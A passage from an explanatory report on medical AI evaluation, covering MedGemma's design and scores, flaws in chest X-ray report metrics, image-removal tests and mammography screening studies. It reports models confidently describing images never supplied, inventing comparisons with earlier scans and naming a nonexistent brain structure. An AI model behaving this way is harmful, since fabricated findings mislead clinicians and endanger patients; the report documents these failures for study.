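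CT scans need another method. A CT scanner measures density on a scale from about −1,000 for air to more than 1,000 for dense bone, but the encoder distinguishes only 256 levels of each colour. If the whole scale were spread over 256 levels, each would cover about eight units, which is too coarse to show fresh bleeding in the brain. The program therefore puts the full range into the red channel, soft tissue into green, and the narrow band from 0 to 80, which matters most for the brain, into blue. Each blue level then covers about a third of a unit.

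Each slice becomes 256 tokens, and the program accepts at most 85 slices, or 21,760 tokens. If a scan is longer, the program takes evenly spaced slices from it. It would use every fourth slice of a 340-slice scan, so the model might not receive any slice showing a small lesion that is visible on only two or three neighbouring slices.

The report compares the MedGemma models with one another and with Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger general model. F1 is in percent here, and the other figures are accuracy:

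| Test | MedGemma 1 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B | MedGemma 1 27B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Med-Gemini's test set, F1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 85.0 |
| Chest X-rays, MAIRA test set, F1 | 40.5 | 41.5 | 40.2 | 39.4 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert, F1 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 49.9 | 51.2 |
| Eye photographs | 64.9 | 76.8 | 75.3 | 63.4 |
| CT scans | 58.2 | 61.1 | 57.8 | 61.0 |
| MRI scans | 51.3 | 64.7 | 57.4 | 55.5 |
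| MedQA | 64.4 | 69.1 | 85.3 | 95.1 |

The first two rows use X-rays from the same Massachusetts centre, but the same model has an F1 of 89.5% in one and 41.5% in the other. A developer could truthfully advertise either score. In Med-Gemini's test set, radiologists had settled the labels, and Google left out cases where a label was missing or uncertain. In the other set, Google counted such cases as negative.

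The two sizes of MedGemma 1 largely repeat the pattern from Med-PaLM M. The larger language model raises the MedQA score by 21 points, but raises the score on each of these chest X-ray tests by no more than two. The exception is eye photographs, where it adds about ten points. Gemini 3 Pro has by far the best exam score in the table but leads on only one of the six image tests. However, the comparison favors MedGemma 1.5 because Google had trained it on other CT and MRI scans from the same providers. Even so, it scores 61.1% on CT, only a few points above the untuned Gemma 3 4B at 54.5%.

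### MedGemma 2

Google changed the design again with MedGemma 2, which Mohta and Golden announced on 3 December 2026. Toolome's *MedGemma 2*, an entry in a directory of biology software, lists the vision encoders of the general model Gemma 4 but not MedSigLIP, and lists images, 3D scans and video as possible inputs. The model's medical knowledge about images now has to come from further training of a general system, as in Med-PaLM M. According to *Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2 可查病歷、分析醫療影像 手機也能離線執行* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, the training data included X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound, tissue slides and videos of operations.

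Google also added tool use to MedGemma 2. The model can query a hospital's patient records and write code for a clinical formula, and a separate program runs the code. On a test of multi-step work with patient records, the larger version completed 86.3% of tasks, compared with 81.3% for the Gemma 4 model of the same class. The tools in these examples are databases and calculators, not the radiology programs that Corrado and Matias had in mind.

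The smaller version of MedGemma 2 scores 82.3% on MedQA, up from 69.1% for its predecessor, according to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026). These scores depend heavily on the test conditions. For example, Nananukul and Kejriwal had measured 85.55% for an earlier MedGemma of about the same size. The scores 自由時報 reports cover patient records, calculations and answers based on supplied documents. None of them measures how well MedGemma 2 reads images, so they can't show whether it got worse at this when Google dropped the medical encoder.

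## Judging machine-written chest X-ray reports

The "findings" section of a chest X-ray report is free text describing the heart, lungs, bones and any tubes, and two good radiologists will word it differently. Researchers usually score a machine's report by comparing it with the reference report, which a radiologist wrote for the same X-ray. Test sets contain thousands of reports, so a program normally does the comparison.

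### What the programs count

Suppose a radiologist wrote the first report below and two machines wrote the others. All three are invented.

| Report | Text | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | The heart is normal in size. The lungs are clear. There is no pneumothorax. | – | – | – |
| Machine A | The heart is normal in size. The lungs are clear. There is pneumothorax. | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
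| Machine B | Normal cardiac silhouette. Clear lungs. No pneumothorax. | 0.26 | 0 | 0.38 |

Machine A has dropped the word "no" and so reports a possible emergency in a healthy patient. Machine B's report is correct, but it scores far lower than Machine A's on the word-overlap measures.

*SLaVA-CXR* (2024) describes BLEU as an average of n-gram precision with a penalty for short reports. An n-gram is a run of *n* words, and precision is the share of the machine's n-grams that also occur in the reference. BLEU-1 counts single words. All 13 words of report A occur in the reference, which has 14, so

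BLEU-1 = (13/13) × e^(1 − 14/13) ≈ 0.93

Five of B's seven words match, and B is half as long as the reference, so its score is (5/7) × e^(1 − 14/7) ≈ 0.26. BLEU-4 also counts matching runs of two, three and four words. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that both reports contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Real reports are longer than these, so a missing "no" usually lowers the score even less.

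Label agreement handles this example better. A program called CheXbert reads each report and marks 14 observations as positive, negative, uncertain or blank, as *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (2025) explains. Researchers compute F1 from the two sets of labels. Report A's label counts as a false positive for pneumothorax, while B's matches the reference. But *GREEN* (2024), which introduced a newer measure, criticises the 14 labels as narrow. The labels also leave out side and size, so a machine that wrote "large right pneumothorax" would get full credit for that finding when the reference had "small left pneumothorax".

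RadGraph F1 includes such details. A program turns each report into a graph of entities, which are body parts and observations, and the relations between them. The score averages the overlap in entities and the overlap in relations. Suppose the program finds the same six entities in the reference and in report A, except that pneumothorax is absent in one and present in the other. Five of the six entities match and so do all the relations, so the score is about 0.92. This dangerous mistake lowers the score no more than a mistake about the size of the heart would. According to *GREEN*, RadGraph F1 correlates poorly with radiologists' judgements.

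RadCliQ combines several of these measures into one score that matches radiologists' opinions more closely, but *FineRadScore* (2024) points out that none of them shows which passage is wrong or how serious the error is. FineRadScore instead has a language model compare the two reports line by line, so its scores again depend on a model's judgement.

### Med-PaLM M's scores

For report writing, Google's team trained and tested Med-PaLM M on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports. The table gives the results in percent for the 84B version, which did best on most measures. The "best earlier" scores come from several systems.

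| Measure | PaLM-E 84B, before medical training | Med-PaLM M 84B | Best earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-F1, 14 findings | 15.40 | 53.56 | 44.20 |
| Macro-F1, 14 findings | 10.11 | 39.83 | 30.70 |
| RadGraph F1 | 11.66 | 26.71 | 24.40 |
| BLEU-1 | 19.86 | 32.31 | 39.48 |
| ROUGE-L | 16.53 | 27.29 | 29.60 |

Micro-F1 pools the decisions on all 14 findings, so common findings affect it most. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the 14 findings' F1 scores. It is lower here because the model did worse on findings that were rare in its training data. The micro-F1 of 53.56% measures accuracy on individual findings, not the share of reports that were right. A model would get about that score if it caught 54% of the findings and 54% of the findings it reported were correct.

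Med-PaLM M scored nine points higher than the earlier systems on the labels and seven points lower on BLEU-1. The labels are better evidence, for the reasons reports A and B illustrate. The untrained PaLM-E's scores also support this, since it had more than 60% of Med-PaLM M's BLEU-1 score but less than 30% of its micro-F1. Evidently a model can use many of the same words as radiologists while getting most of the findings wrong.

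### Four radiologists and 246 X-rays

Google's team also asked four thoracic radiologists in India to judge the reports. *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* describes the study, which used one image from each of 246 cases in the MIMIC-CXR test set. Because the model would receive only a single image, the team left out cases whose original report mentioned several views or an earlier scan. That made the comparison fairer to the model, but it also removed a routine part of a radiologist's work, comparing a new scan with an earlier one.

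For each case, one radiologist saw the X-ray, the reason for the examination and four findings sections in random order. One section came from the original report and the others came from the three sizes of Med-PaLM M. The radiologist ranked them by overall quality without knowing their sources.

| Findings written by | Ranked best of four | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original radiologist | 37.14% | – |
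| Med-PaLM M 84B | 25.78% | 40.50% |
| Med-PaLM M 12B | 19.49% | 34.05% |
| Med-PaLM M 562B | 17.59% | 32.00% |

The study's best-known number, 40.50%, is the share of comparisons in which a report from the best of the three models was preferred to the radiologist's original. The original was preferred in about six cases in ten. With 246 cases, the margin of error is roughly six points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the original's lead. In the paired ratings of Med-PaLM 2's text answers, by contrast, physicians mostly preferred the model. Still, 40.50% is a respectable result for a single-image model in 2023.

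In a separate task, all four radiologists marked errors and omissions in every machine-written report, with the original beside it for reference. These are the average numbers per report:

| Faults per report | 12B | 84B | 562B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical errors | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Clinical errors marked significant | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Omissions | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Omissions marked significant | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
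| All errors, including mentions of absent views or scans | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

The paper's introduction gives 0.25 "clinically significant errors" per report for the best model. The appendix shows that this figure covers all clinical errors, meaning errors in a finding's presence, location or severity, and that the radiologists considered slightly fewer, 0.23 per report, significant. Including significant omissions, the 84B model made about 32 significant faults per 100 reports. The share of reports with a significant fault could be lower, since some may have had several.

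Over half of the 84B model's errors were references to views or earlier scans that it had never received. Many training reports contain phrases such as "compared to the prior radiograph", and the model had learned to write them. Google's team counted these references as non-clinical errors. But a doctor who reads that a shadow is unchanged since the last X-ray may decide not to investigate it, so an invented comparison could harm the patient.

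Google's team described the model's error rate as comparable to that of human radiologists, but the human figure came from an earlier study of the same collection. The four radiologists in India did not mark errors in the original reports, so nobody applied the same standard to both sets of reports. They also often disagreed about which passages in a report were wrong.

### Why the original report is an imperfect standard

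All the automatic measures treat the original report as correct and complete. That may not always be true, since radiologists ranked the 84B model's version above the original in two cases out of five. Where they were right, the measures would still have lowered the model's score for each difference from the original.

Radiologists also write to answer a colleague's question, and they may leave out findings they don't think are worth mentioning. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* points out that a finding missing from a report may be absent or merely unmentioned. If a machine correctly reports an old rib fracture that the radiologist left out, the fracture could be counted as a false alarm.

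Some of the radiologists' original reports contain information that no reader could get from the image. For example, a radiologist who writes that the fluid "has decreased" has looked at an earlier X-ray. A model given just the current image can match that sentence only by guessing.

Models can also learn mistakes from human reports. In May 2024, Google researchers published a paper on Med-Gemini's work with medical images. One example in it, a report on a head CT scan, mentioned an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", as Futurism's *Heads, Shoulders, Knees, and Basilar Ganglia* recounts. An infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood, but the brain has no basilar ganglia. It has basal ganglia, a group of structures deep inside it, and a basilar artery. The paper's authors missed the error, which also appeared in Google's blog post about the model. The neurologist Bryan Moore pointed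 it out more than a year later.

Google corrected the blog post without an announcement and later added an explanation. According to InsideHook's *Google's Medical AI Hallucinated a Nonexistent Part of the Brain*, the company said that "basilar" was a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model had learned from its training data, and that the meaning was unchanged. That is plausible, and most neurologists would probably guess what the phrase meant, but a hurried reader could think of the basilar artery, where a problem calls for different treatment.

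The paper was a preprint, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1164*, so its authors missed the error before any journal reviewers had checked it. Automatic scoring would have done little to catch the error, because one wrong word hardly affects BLEU. If the reference contained the same mis-transcription, repeating it would have raised the machine's score.

### Removing or swapping the image

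A report can match its reference even if the model made little use of the X-ray. Med-PaLM M's prompt included the reason for the examination, and one example mentions malaise and pneumonia. A model could write about pneumonia from that text alone. Researchers test whether a model uses the image by removing or replacing it while keeping the question the same.

Most of these tests use questions rather than full reports, because answers are easier to compare. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Microsoft researchers removed the images from two sets of quiz questions from medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. They also picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. With five options, guessing gives 20%. The table shows accuracy in percent with and without images:

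| Model | NEJM | JAMA | 175 image-dependent questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 / 67.6 | 86.6 / 82.9 | 66.3 / 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 / 65.0 | 84.8 / 74.9 | 67.4 / 37.1 |
| o3 | 80.9 / 67.0 | 84.8 / 82.7 | 61.7 / 37.7 |

The JAMA questions describe the patient so fully that the image adds little. More surprisingly, the models did much better than guessing on the 175 questions. GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4% on them because it usually refused to answer without the image, as a doctor would want.

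The answer options seem to have helped the others. When the Microsoft team replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's score without images dropped to 20.0%. With images, it rose to 90.9%, so GPT-5 was clearly getting information from the images.

For 40 questions, the team swapped the image for one that made a previously wrong option right. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The team took this as a sign that models rely on learned pairings of images and answers, though the new images may have been harder. But GPT-5 must have used the new image in many cases, because if it had ignored the images and repeated its old answers, it could have scored at most about 17%.

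Models may also fail to detect that an image is missing. In *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford team asked leading models about images without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. When asked for a diagnosis, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases more often than it gave a normal result or no diagnosis. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, such a model might still report a melanoma.

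The same team trained a small text-only model on questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since it had no images, it must have worked out many of the answers from the wording of the questions, so a high score on ReXVQA is poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

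Swapping X-rays between patients is a more informative test than removing them. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, 2,548 yes-or-no questions. When a system correctly answered whether a finding was present, they repeated the question with each of two replacement X-rays. The answer should have changed when the replacement came from a patient with the opposite label for that finding, and stayed the same when it came from a patient with the same label.

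| System | Accuracy, all questions | Answers changed, opposite label | Answers changed, same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.8% | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 65.0% | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 58.2% | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| MedGemma 27B, text only | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 4 119B | 46.6% | 15.0% | 13.6% |

LLaVA-Med, a medical model that receives the image, answered "yes" to everything. Mistral changed its answers about as often when it should have kept them as when it should have changed them. The top three used the image only partly, since they kept about half of their correct answers when the X-ray contradicted them. The text-only MedGemma beat two systems that had the X-rays. It scored 91.8% on a subset of 452 questions where the finding was always present, mainly because it nearly always said "yes".

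On a balanced set, a text-only model can't do better than chance, because it gets the same question about healthy and ill patients. Similarly, Med-PaLM M's prompts for classifying chest X-rays differed between patients only in the view, so most of its AUC of 79% must have come from the images. However, the model could have used something in them other than the disease, such as marks left by a particular scanner. Its written reports are harder to judge because their prompts also gave the reason for the examination.

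Swapping a whole X-ray changes the patient's bones, build and other features along with the disease. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) describes a narrower test, in which researchers erased only the lesion and compared the result with a matched edit elsewhere. As the title indicates, models kept giving answers that the image no longer supported.

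### General models and radiologists on hard cases

Lotfinia and colleagues also compared the systems with radiologists on 200 balanced questions about chest X-rays. Two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The systems were all open-weight, and stronger general models have come closer to radiologists on other tests.

The best record of AI models' progress is a test from Ashoka University in India. The first version, described in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* by Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), used 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, each with one clear diagnosis. Radiologists, trainees and five AI models had to name the diagnosis, and a partly correct answer earned half a point. Radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and GPT-5, the best of the models, 30%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%. On the 13 X-rays alone, radiologists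 scored 89% and GPT-5 31%.

Two months later, the same team tested a new model in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025). Gemini scored 51% through its website and an average of 57% over three runs through Google's API. The website score beat the trainees by only three points out of 50, which could be luck, but luck is much less likely to explain the jump from 30%.

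By July 2026 the team had a second version with 200 cases, 16 models and a different way of scoring. Readers rated their confidence in each answer and could say "I don't know", which scored zero. A confident right answer earned full points, and a confident wrong one lost as many. With 2,000 points available, a reader who got 60% of cases right and 40% wrong, always with full confidence, would score

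2,000 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 400

A reader who got the same 60% right but admitted ignorance on the rest would score 1,200.

According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 points and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro had almost caught up with the radiologists. The remaining gap was largely in knowing when not to answer. Open-weight and specialised medical models were particularly bad at this, attempting nearly every case and often giving wrong answers with medium or high confidence. Developers have since released stronger models, so the gap may have narrowed further.

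Another comparison was already more favourable to the models in August 2025. Morton's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* describes a study in *Radiology* in which the best model matched expert radiologists on quiz questions from the Radiological Society of North America. The choice of cases may explain much of the difference from the first RadLE results. Ashoka's team picked images that separate experts from beginners and kept them private, while quiz questions can contain clues in the text.

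Neither test requires a full report. A reader who names the main diagnosis gets full marks even after missing a second abnormality, which a report would have to mention. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven leading systems 32 real cases and found that the models stopped reading an image at the first finding and relied on a misleading patient history over what the image showed. Each case contained a feature known to cause such mistakes, so the results don't measure how often they happen with ordinary patients. One of the three researchers works for FutrBridge, a company that invites AI developers to test their models on the 28 unpublished cases.

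## Mammograms: a benchmark result compared with a screening study

Researchers usually check a chest X-ray report against another radiologist's report. They can check mammogram results more strictly by waiting a few years to see which women turn out to have cancer. Google has published mammogram results of both kinds. Med-PaLM M, its general medical model of 2023, matched stored labels on a benchmark, while a separate system built only for mammograms was studied in the UK's National Health Service (NHS).

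### Med-PaLM M's three scores

The Med-PaLM M team used two public collections of mammograms. VinDr-Mammo comes from two hospitals in Hanoi, where radiologists rated each breast on the BI-RADS scale from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (highly suggestive of cancer). The model received one whole image and had to predict the radiologists' rating. CBIS-DDSM contains scans of film mammograms, from which the model received only a patch around a mass (a lump) or calcifications (small calcium deposits). It had to classify the abnormality as malignant, benign, or benign with no need to call the woman back.

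*Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* gives these AUCs for the three sizes of the model:

| Task | Test images | 12B | 84B | 562B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-Mammo, rating from 1 to 5 | 4,000 | 66.29% | 71.76% | 71.42% |
| CBIS-DDSM, masses | 378 | 70.11% | 73.09% | 73.31% |
| CBIS-DDSM, calcifications | 326 | 81.40% | 82.22% | 80.90% |

The paper's headline figures are the best in each row, so they come from two different versions of the model. The 71.76% is higher than the earlier record of 64.50%, but that record was set by a vision encoder with only 9.7 million parameters.

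Each figure is a plain average of one AUC per category. On VinDr-Mammo, telling a normal breast from one with a harmless finding therefore counts as much as picking out a probable cancer. Only about 45 of the 4,000 test images (two views each of some 22 breasts) have a rating of 5, but the AUC for that rating makes up a fifth of the score. The ratings are also radiologists' opinions, and the radiologists may have missed some cancers.

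### What 224 pixels leave of a mammogram

Med-PaLM M's low image resolution, 224 × 224 pixels, is a bigger problem for mammograms than for chest X-rays. Google's dedicated screening system rejects any mammogram smaller than 3,000 × 2,000 pixels (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). Shrinking an image of that size to a height of 224 pixels merges about 180 original pixels into each new one.

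If the image covers 24 cm from top to bottom, each remaining pixel spans about 1.1 mm. A round speck of calcium 0.3 mm across fills only 6% of a pixel, so averaging removes most of its contrast. Radiologists also look at the shapes of the specks and how they cluster, but the image can't show the shape of a speck smaller than a pixel.

Med-PaLM M's highest score, 82.22%, was nevertheless on calcifications. The cropping probably helped. If a patch covers 3 cm of the breast, 224 pixels give a resolution of 0.13 mm, fine enough to show many of the specks. But someone had already found the specks and drawn a box around them. The score doesn't measure the ability to find them, which is much of the job in screening.

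### General models in 2025 and 2026

Later general-purpose models still do poorly on mammograms. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 judged malignancy correctly in 52.8% of cases from the EMBED collection, compared with a published 82.3% for Mammo-CLIP, a specialised model. GPT-5 gave the right BI-RADS rating in 36.9% of cases on one collection and 69.3% on another.

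Small downloadable models do no better. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested four, including MedGemma 4B, in November. When asked directly for a BI-RADS rating, none was more accurate than a program that always gives the most common rating.

Abbasian Ardakani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction*, compared ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonnet 4.6 and Muse Spark with three radiologists on mammograms from 179 women. The models read each case twice, once with a hand-drawn outline of any lesion. The radiologists never received the outlines. These are the results on ordinary digital mammograms:

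| Measure | Models, no outline | Models, with outline | Radiologists, no outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision on biopsy | 64–71% | 61–75% | 85–90% |
| AUC for cancer | 0.656–0.728 | 0.759–0.874 | 0.805–0.883 |

With outlines, the best models' AUCs overlapped with the radiologists', which suggests that much of the models' difficulty lies in finding the lesion. But even with outlines, Gemini recommended a biopsy for 214 of 215 breasts, including 83 of the 84 that didn't need one according to the reference ratings.

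The team supplied the images as JPEG files, which may have obscured fine calcifications. But the collection is public, so its images may have been in the models' training data. Developers have released newer models since the tests in early 2026.

### From stored images to patients

Even a perfect benchmark score would leave several questions open before a hospital could rely on a system. Other kinds of study can answer them:

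| Kind of study | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How often a model matches the reference labels on stored images | Whether the images, labels and mix of cases resemble those in a clinic |
| Past cases with follow-up | How many cancers a system would have flagged, including ones doctors missed, and how many healthy women | Whether its threshold suits current machines and patients, and how doctors would respond |
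| Silent live running | Whether the system works with current equipment, and how often it raises an alarm | Whether patients benefit, since nobody acts on the output |
| Randomised trial | What changes for patients when clinics use the system | Whether other software, or the same software used differently, would have the same effect |

Researchers also run reader studies, in which doctors judge stored cases while seeing an AI system's output. These studies show how doctors respond to the output, but the doctors' judgements don't affect any patient's care. *Performance of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening programmes*, a systematic review, accepts reader studies alongside randomised trials and studies of past cases.

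### Google's screening system on past cases

Google's mammography system takes the four standard images from a screening appointment, decides whether the woman needs further tests, and draws boxes around suspicious areas. It is not a language model and can't answer questions or explain its decisions. Google trained it on data from 76,142 women, mostly in the UK.

The NHS invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Two people read each one, and an arbitration panel settles disagreements. Some centres also send the panel every case that either reader wants to recall for tests. Kelly and colleagues tested the system on mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services, most of whom had attended in 2015 or 2016. They replaced women whose images Google had already used for training or testing.

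The team followed the records for 39 months and counted 2,001 cancers. The initial screening had found 876 of them, another 336 were interval cancers, which are found between screening appointments, and 789 were found at the next screening round. Measured against these outcomes, the system had a sensitivity of 0.541 and a specificity of 0.943, compared with 0.437 and 0.952 for the first human reader.

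Both sensitivities look poor because some of the later cancers may have been invisible or not yet present when the women had their mammograms. Counting only cancers found at the original screening raises the system's sensitivity to 0.913. That figure is easier to compare with older studies, but it excludes cancers that the system detected but the original readers missed.

The system flagged 25.0% of the women who later had an interval cancer, but its boxes correctly marked the tumour in only 58.1% of the flagged cases, or about 15% of all interval cancers. A flag with the box in the wrong place might still lead to a diagnosis, because the woman would have more tests, but it is weaker evidence that the system detected the cancer.

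If 100 of 10,000 women have a cancer by the study's definition, then at the overall rates the system flags 100 × 0.541 ≈ 54 of them. It also flags 9,900 × (1 − 0.943) ≈ 564 of the other 9,900 women.

| Among 10,000 women | Google's system | First reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 54 | 44 |
| Cancers missed | 46 | 56 |
| Healthy women flagged | 564 | 475 |
| Healthy women cleared | 9,336 | 9,425 |

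The system finds ten more cancers and flags 89 more healthy women, or about nine extra false alarms for each extra cancer. Many people would accept that trade-off, particularly because arbitration can remove false alarms before anyone calls the women back.

Kelly and colleagues describe the specificity as "noninferior", meaning that it was no more than five percentage points below the first reader's, a margin they had fixed in advance. That margin is generous, because a five-point drop would add 495 false alarms in this example and more than double the total. The measured loss was much smaller, at 0.9 points, so the result is better than "noninferior" suggests.

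Performance also depended on whether the woman had been screened before. At first screens, where readers have no earlier mammogram for comparison, the system recalled 7.1% of women and the first reader recalled 11.8%. The system had fewer false positives at first screens but more across all the women, although O'Hare wrote in a statement for Imperial College London that it had "fewer false positives".

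### Silent running at 12 sites

Between November 2023 and February 2024, the team connected the system to 12 screening sites in London. It processed 9,266 new cases, and the median time from mammogram to result was 17.7 minutes. Its output did not affect anyone's care.

The team had chosen the alarm threshold using older data, and it turned out to be too sensitive. After about two weeks they raised it. The table gives the share of women recalled by the system and by the first reader:

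| | Service 1, system / reader | Service 2, system / reader |
|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 11.3% / 3.8% | 12.3% / 5.3% |
| Adjusted threshold | 6.7% / 4.7% | 10.0% / 4.7% |

The target was a recall rate no more than two points above the first reader's. The adjustment met this target at one service but left the recall rate at the other more than five points above the first reader's.

The system still ranked cases well, with an AUC for individual breasts of 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms when the team used comparable definitions of cancer. The problem was the cut-off, and newer X-ray machines were one likely cause. In the past cases, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model from the manufacturer Hologic, compared with 6.3% on an older one. Human readers had also become more selective since 2016.

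If clinics had acted on the original threshold, the system would have sent far more women to arbitration than planned. The silent run exposed this without harming anyone. It provides weaker evidence about accuracy, since it included only 73 cancers and three months of follow-up.

### When the readers and the AI disagree

Kelly and colleagues used the past cases to simulate replacing the second reader with the AI, and counted cancers flagged by either the first reader or the AI before arbitration. Detection rose by 17.7% at services that arbitrate all recalls and by 20.2% at those that arbitrate only disagreements. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) then tested the effect of using the AI when people make the final decision.

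They selected 50,000 women from two London centres and kept 45,602. These are probably not new cases. The number of women and cancers at each centre almost matches the larger study, so the results are a further analysis of much the same group rather than an independent confirmation. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases. The table shows the share of cancers recalled before and after they did so:

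| Cancers | Two human readers, before / after | Human and AI, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screening | 100% / 92.6% | 99.1% / 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% / 5.9% | 32.4% / 8.8% |
| Found at the next round | 12.8% / 5.5% | 34.0% / 8.1% |
| All | 55.7% / 48.0% | 65.4% / 49.2% |

Arbitration removed nearly all of the AI's advantage. Google's *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* highlights the 25% of interval cancers that its "experimental research AI system" identified, but a patient benefits only if the arbitration panel agrees to recall her. The final detection rates did not differ significantly, at 7.8 per 1,000 women with the AI and 7.6 without it.

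The panels overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI. They had some reason to be sceptical, since they also overruled 2,307 false ones, about 25 for every correct one. The team knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women. The AI had marked only the cancer in 24 of those 84 and had missed its location entirely in 36. Readers complained that the system flagged too many calcifications. They also found it unreliable for women with earlier mammograms, which the system doesn't use.

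Warren and colleagues suggest that better explanations might have saved some of the correct recalls. This is the best argument in these studies for the talking assistant that Google described in 2023. *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* similarly criticises specialised mammogram systems because they can't explain a prediction or discuss it with a doctor. But a fluent explanation could also persuade a panel to accept more false alarms, and neither NHS study tested such explanations.

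The main benefit was saved time. With the AI as second reader, people made 46% fewer initial reads, even though two humans still had to read the 8.7% of cases that the system couldn't process. Arbitrations rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single read, total reading time still falls by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second. The UK is short of radiologists, so equal detection with less work would be valuable. In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) wrote for Google that the system has yet to be proven effective in live clinical practice.

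### A randomised trial in Sweden

A different company's product has already been tested in a randomised trial in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard reading by two radiologists. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as Transpara, from ScreenPoint Medical. It determined whether one or two radiologists would read each case and helped them find suspicious areas.

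| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The sensitivities are higher than in the NHS studies partly because the Swedish team did not count cancers found at the next screening round as missed. The useful comparison is between the two Swedish groups. Random assignment made the groups alike apart from chance differences, and radiologists acted on the AI's output, so the trial measured the AI's effect on real screening decisions.

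The study mainly tested whether screening with AI would lead to more interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of that range is just below the limit the team had set, a 20% increase, which supports the claim that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this measure. The result doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the data are also compatible with an 18% increase. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031).

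The result doesn't necessarily apply to Google's system in the UK. The software is different, and so is its role, because Google's system replaced the second reader in every case it could process. Swedish women are also screened every 1.5 to 2 years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The UK's three-year interval leaves more time for cancers to appear between appointments. A UK trial called EDITH is to compare several AI tools at 30 sites.

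## Studies of doctors and patients using a model

People can ignore a language model's good advice, just as the NHS panels overruled correct alarms from Google's mammography system. Errors can also arise earlier, when the user describes the problem to the model. Google's tests of Med-PaLM 2 used single, ready-made questions, so they left out both steps.

An invented example shows how much depends on what people do with the advice. Suppose a doctor and a model diagnose the same 100 patients separately:

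| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 65 | 20 |
| Model wrong | 10 | 5 |

The doctor is right about 75 patients and the model about 85. Now the doctor sees the model's answers and may switch to them. If the doctor accepts a share *a* of the model's 20 good corrections and a share *b* of its 10 bad ones, the number of right diagnoses is

75 + 20*a* − 10*b*

The model alone scores 85%, so a doctor who always follows it also scores 85%, while one who ignores it stays at 75%. A doctor who could perfectly tell good corrections from bad ones would score 95%. Accepting half of each gives 80%, which is worse than the model alone. Over-reliance means a high *b*. If the doctor accepts 60% of the bad corrections and only 20% of the good ones, the score falls to 73%, below the 75% the doctor would get without the model.

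### Members of the public with a chatbot

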